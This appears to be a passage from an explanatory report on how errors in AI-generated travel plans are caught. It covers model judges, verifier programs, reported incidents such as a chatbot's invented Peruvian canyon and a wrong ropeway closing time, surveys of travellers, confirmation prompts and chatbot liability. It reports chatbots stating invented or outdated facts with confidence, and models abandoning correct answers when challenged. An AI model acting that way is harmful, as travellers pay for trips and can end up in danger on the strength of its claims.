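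Model judges come fairly close to people on matters of taste. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), GPT-4o and human raters scored how well 100 plans suited the traveller, and their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers had deliberately made some plans much more personalized than others, which probably made agreement easier. In *GroupTravelBench*, which used a five-point scale, the judge's scores differed from those of individual raters by an average of 0.77 points, only 0.15 more than the figure for disagreement among the raters. Cheng and colleagues found a similarly small gap.

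The choice of judge still affects the result. *Trip+* used four models as judges to rate comfort, schedule, budget and preferences, and ranked 18 planning models by each judge's scores. The average correlation between two judges' rankings was 0.652, so a planner that one judge ranks highly may rank noticeably lower with another.

This agreement doesn't show that a model judge can recognise an impossible stop, because a person who only reads the plan can't tell whether the museum is open either, and may give the same high score. *TREK* excludes model judges on the grounds that they are biased and unstable and can't certify that a plan is executable. Excluding them is reasonable for a benchmark in which fixed rules can decide every question, but a travel company also has to consider whether its customers will enjoy the trip.

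For a stadium tour, code should check whether each ballpark exists, hosts a game that day and is reachable in time. The model can critique its own plan first, since this takes little compute, but any stop it flags should be looked up rather than deleted. Comparing samples from the model can help choose which details to look up first, but every stop should still be looked up, even when the samples agree. A model judge is better reserved for assessing pace, variety and theme after the plan has passed the other checks.

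A model can also write the code for a new check. In *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests checking programs written by models, 88% to 96% of wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every test case they received. Running each new checker on one plan known to be good would expose most such programs before they are used.

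## What travellers and users catch

When no program checks a plan, the last check is the traveller or someone they happen to meet. In the best-documented cases, that person found the error only after the traveller had paid or was already at the stop.

### A canyon in Peru and a ropeway in Japan

In 2025 the BBC reported that two tourists in Peru had planned a hike to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, a trekking guide, saw their screenshot and described it as "confidently written and full of vivid adjectives", according to ZME Science's *Why Trusting AI to Plan Your Vacation Could Be a Total Disaster*. He said the name combined two places that had nothing to do with the description.

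According to Futurism's *AI Endangering Tourists by Sending Them to Nonexistent Landmarks in Hazardous Locations*, Gongora Meza overheard the tourists and stopped them. They had already spent nearly $160 to be dropped off on a rural road with no guide and no real destination. It is unclear whether they had taken the ride by then, whether they got any money back, or which chatbot made up the canyon. Gongora Meza warned that a plan like this can leave people at 4,000 metres without oxygen or a phone signal.

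Humantay Lake is a real place in the same mountains, so a place lookup could return it as a false match, just as a search for the Weldborough hot springs could return the hotel.

Dana Yao and her husband, Robert, used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike on Mount Misen, near Hiroshima in Japan. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1635* (2026), ChatGPT gave 5:30 p.m. as the time of the last ropeway down, but the couple discovered at the summit that the service had already closed. The database's editors think this happened earlier in 2025, but they have no exact date, and the entry mentions no financial loss.

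ChatGPT's closing time may have been out of date rather than invented. The operator's page, Miyajima Ropeway's *Hours, Fares & Facilities*, gives 4:30 p.m. as the last return. An undated French leaflet from Visit Miyajima Japan gives 5:30 p.m., the same time as ChatGPT, with different hours in some months. The leaflet is only a possible explanation, because nobody has shown where ChatGPT got its time. Travellers have also missed the last car without using a chatbot. Ryan (2018), in *A Tale of Two Hikers*, tells a thinly disguised story about a couple who reached the station at about 5:23 p.m. and found that the last car had left at 5:00.

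The sunset plan seems to have had a second fault that the couple could have found without knowing the real hours. Between January and late September, when the BBC's report appeared, the sun sets in Hiroshima no earlier than about 5:10 p.m. The operator allows an hour or more for the walk from the upper station to the summit and back, so the way down takes about half an hour. Anyone who stayed at the summit until sunset would have reached the station at about 5:40 p.m. at the earliest, too late for the 5:30 p.m. departure that ChatGPT had given the couple.

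Other reported errors came to light in different ways. Two of the cases below come from Boston 25 News' *Bad travel advice from AI*, a light-hearted list written for the betting company Bodog, so their details are less certain. The Vancouver case comes from the OECD's *Hikers Stranded on Unnecessary Mountain After Relying on ChatGPT* (2025), whose summary is machine-written.

| Faulty advice | Who noticed, and when | Reported cost |
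|---|---|---|
| An invented Lisbon venue where magicians perform | A travel writer, who pressed ChatGPT for more details | None |
| No visa needed for Chile | The traveller, when he couldn't board his flight in Mexico City | A missed conference |
| Wrong bus times on a ski trip in Japan | The head of a travel company, waiting in the snow | A taxi ride |
| A hiking route near Vancouver that ignored the weather | Two hikers, stranded on a snowy mountain | A rescue by local teams |

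Only the writer in Lisbon found the error by questioning the chatbot. This is easy to do, but it is a weak test because a model can also withdraw a correct answer when challenged. The ski traveller was testing ChatGPT's advice and still ended up in the snow, though he may have followed it just to see what would happen.

These cases can't show how often travellers catch errors early, because journalists are unlikely to report on someone who looks up the ropeway's hours at home and changes the plan.

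### Surveys of noticed errors

Surveys reach some of those people. The most specific figures come from Greetwell, a travel concierge company, which wrote the article published as Boston 25 News' *Survey*. In August 2026 it surveyed 1,000 US adults who had taken an overnight leisure trip in the past year. Of these, 485 had used or tried AI for travel, and they reported the following problems:

- incorrect prices, hours or other details (27%)
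- something fully booked or unavailable (21%)
- a suggestion that was wrong for what they had asked (17%)
- a place, tour or activity that didn't exist (16%)
- a business that had closed permanently (10%)

Respondents could choose more than one problem, and 55% chose at least one. With 485 people, sampling error alone gives a range of about 13% to 19% for the share who chose nonexistent places, and the survey's weighting probably widens it. According to the article, 53% of respondents had used or tried AI, which would be 530 people rather than 485. Weighting might explain the difference, or the 485 might exclude the 5% who tried AI and didn't find it useful.

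The 16% is a share of people, so the share of invented stops could be much lower. If each person had received 50 recommendations and errors were independent, one invented stop in about 290 recommendations would produce this result.

People can report only the errors they notice. A traveller who skips an invented café for lack of time never finds out that it was invented. Others may report a real place as nonexistent because they couldn't find it. Greetwell's published results also don't separate errors noticed at home from those noticed on the trip.

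Other companies have asked similar questions:

| Survey | Commissioned by | AI users in the sample | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, April 2024 | Sainsbury's Bank, which sells travel money | About 200 | Incorrect information: about one in three |
| Published March 2026 | Civitatis, which sells tours | Under 40% of more than 7,000 | Incorrect or outdated information: nearly half |
| US, June 2026 | Qlik, a data software company | Not stated | Hallucinations: 18%. Plans disrupted or ruined: 15% |

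The British survey seems to be the one that the BBC cited. PlanetWare's *Why Rick Steves Cautions Travelers About Using AI To Plan A Trip* describes a 2024 survey in the BBC article in which about 33% had received incorrect information, and Rihlat Travel News attributes the same figure to Sainsbury's. *How to Use AI for Travel Planning* (2024), from Sainsbury's Bank, reports a survey of 2,000 people, of whom only one in ten had used AI for travel. With about 200 users, the margin of error gives a range of roughly 26% to 40%. The chatbots they used are also more than two years old. Over 90% of the users said that AI had improved the experience of planning, so many must have come across an error and still found the tool useful.

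Civitatis had a larger sample but older respondents. More than 65% were over 46, according to TravelMole's *Study* (2026). Civitatis released the results alongside a campaign called "Travel is Human", so it had an obvious interest in what they showed.

The Qlik figures are the hardest to interpret. Quirk's (2026) lists hallucinations among travellers' "top frustrations", so some people may have chosen the item because hallucinations annoy them in general. The 15% agreed that AI mistakes had disrupted or ruined a trip and had put them off using AI again, so the figure may leave out people who had such a trip but kept using the tools.

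Only organisations with something to sell seem to have run surveys of this kind. Of the four surveys, only Greetwell's counts invented places separately, and its respondents reported them less often than incorrect prices, hours or other details.

### Why people overlook false stops

Travellers usually ask for a plan because they don't know the area, so they lack the knowledge to spot a false stop. Gongora Meza could reject the canyon at once because he works in those mountains.

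Travellers cannot tell from the name of a real place whether it will be open. Elliott Confidential's *Why the brave new world of AI travel planning is already broken* quotes Chris Dyer, an AI expert who planned a family trip to Japan with several models. A ferry time was wrong, a museum with timed entry had sold out, a temple was under renovation, a restaurant had started to require reservations, and the transit times were too short. Dyer knew more about AI than most travellers do, but he could not have learned from the itinerary that the temple was closed.

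Checking is also tedious, because most stops are right. Suppose again that 2% of stops are wrong and that it takes three minutes to look one up. A 30-stop tour takes an hour and a half to check, and 55% of the time the traveller finds nothing wrong. On average, each error found takes

3 minutes / 0.02 = 150 minutes

of checking. By the same arithmetic, a lookup saves time only if the error would cost the traveller more than two and a half hours. That justifies looking up the last ropeway of the day or the start of a remote hike, but probably not a café in central Boston.

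People respond to errors when they notice them. *When ChatGPT Gives Incorrect Answers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments in which participants considered ChatGPT's travel information more accurate and trustworthy, and were more inclined to visit, when it contained no incorrect information. In the Greetwell survey, 21% of the people who had met a problem said their trust in AI had declined over the past year, compared with 5% of the others. The survey can't show that the problems caused the difference.

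In a preliminary study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that a model's explanations made people more accurate at judging plans but had little effect on trust. They compared people's trust in language models and in classical planning programs, using a task written in PDDL, the formal language that the validator VAL reads. Trust depended mainly on whether the plans were correct. Letting the model refine its plan showed some potential to increase trust but did not make people significantly more accurate.

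The refinement result is the more worrying one for travellers, because a person who asks a chatbot to double-check an itinerary may trust the tidier version more without being any better at spotting the wrong closing time. Explanations may also help less in travel. In a formal task, the stated rules determine whether a plan works, so an explanation can point to the relevant rule. But an explanation of the Mount Misen plan would probably have repeated the incorrect claim that the last ropeway left at 5:30 p.m.

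### What a confirmation prompt confirms

Travellers seem to want an agent to ask before it buys anything, as OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to do. In the Greetwell survey, 68% of respondents didn't trust AI to book flights unsupervised, and 54% didn't trust it even with restaurant reservations.

A confirmation prompt lets the user stop a purchase they don't want. It is much less useful for finding a false stop, because the place and time it shows usually come from the plan that contains the error. If the agent has confused Portland, Maine, with Portland, Oregon, the user sees a real hotel at a real price in "Portland" and may well approve it.

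Purchase prompts also tend to appear at the stops that are least likely to be invented. A ticket office can't normally sell a seat at a game that isn't on its schedule, so trying to buy one checks whether the game exists. The canyon in Peru, the summit of Mount Misen and the hot springs at Weldborough needed no ticket, so an agent could have planned all three visits without asking for permission. The tourists in Peru did pay for a ride, but it took them to a real road, so a prompt for that payment would have been accurate, except perhaps about the reason for the journey.

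A better time to ask is before the first non-refundable payment, because someone who has already bought flights to Houston loses much more when a later stop turns out to be impossible. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people supervising an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, included an early check of this kind. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, users edited it, and only then did the agent turn it into actions, which it presented one at a time. The tasks included itinerary planning and currency transactions, all in a simulated environment, so no participant could lose a real booking. Early editing lets users see how the stops fit together, which they can't see from a prompt for a single purchase, but they still need outside information to tell whether each stop is right.

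### Sources, unchecked items and maps

An interface can supply some of those facts. Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing such interfaces on travel plans with known errors, so the reported cases are the best guide to what each might catch.

At Mount Misen, a link beside each closing time would have helped if it led to the operator's page, but a link to the old leaflet would have made the wrong time look more reliable. The interface should therefore also show who published the information and when. Even the operator's regular hours aren't enough, because the ropeway stops in bad weather and for maintenance twice a year, around February and July. Links can also lead to pages that are entirely false, as at Weldborough. Civitatis invented a destination, the Island of San Elías, for its campaign about unreliable travel information.

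Marking unchecked items would save the traveller time. If a program has confirmed 27 of 30 stops against current records, the traveller can look up the other three in nine minutes instead of spending an hour and a half on the whole list. However, people may stop thinking about the confirmed 27. The program should therefore show what it checked beside each tick, since a stop with a confirmed address may still be closed on the day of the visit.

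A map makes large errors of position easy to see. People noticed the stop in the Gulf of Mexico because the agent had drawn it on a map, although the presenters passed over it. Boston 25 News reports that Notion AI gave a traveller based in Hanoi a day trip to Ba Na Hills, 1,400 km there and back. A plotted route would have exposed that error too, but smaller errors of this kind are only visible if the map also shows travel times. A map can't show that a ropeway or trail has closed. According to ZME Science, one traveller learned from Facebook that the trail to Laurel Falls, in the Smoky Mountains, had been closed for 18 months.

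### Who pays for a false plan

The travellers in these accounts seem to have borne most of their losses themselves, and none of the accounts mentions a refund or a legal claim. Other people also had to spend time and effort, including the search and rescue teams that fetched the hikers near Vancouver.

A Canadian ruling shows that a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells a customer. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline's website chatbot told a passenger he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and it refused him the discount. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

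The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and its facts differ from those of the Peru and Japan cases. Air Canada sold the ticket and ran the chatbot, which described the airline's own policy. The driver in Peru presumably provided the ride that the tourists had bought, and the company behind the chatbot had sold them no part of the trip. A tourist with a claim like theirs would need a different argument.

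It is less clear who would pay if an agent booked a real hotel in the wrong city. The hotel would have provided what the agent ordered, and the agent's developer could point out that the user had approved the purchase. The user could reply that they had approved the price, but the agent had chosen the city. No published ruling seems to have settled such a dispute.
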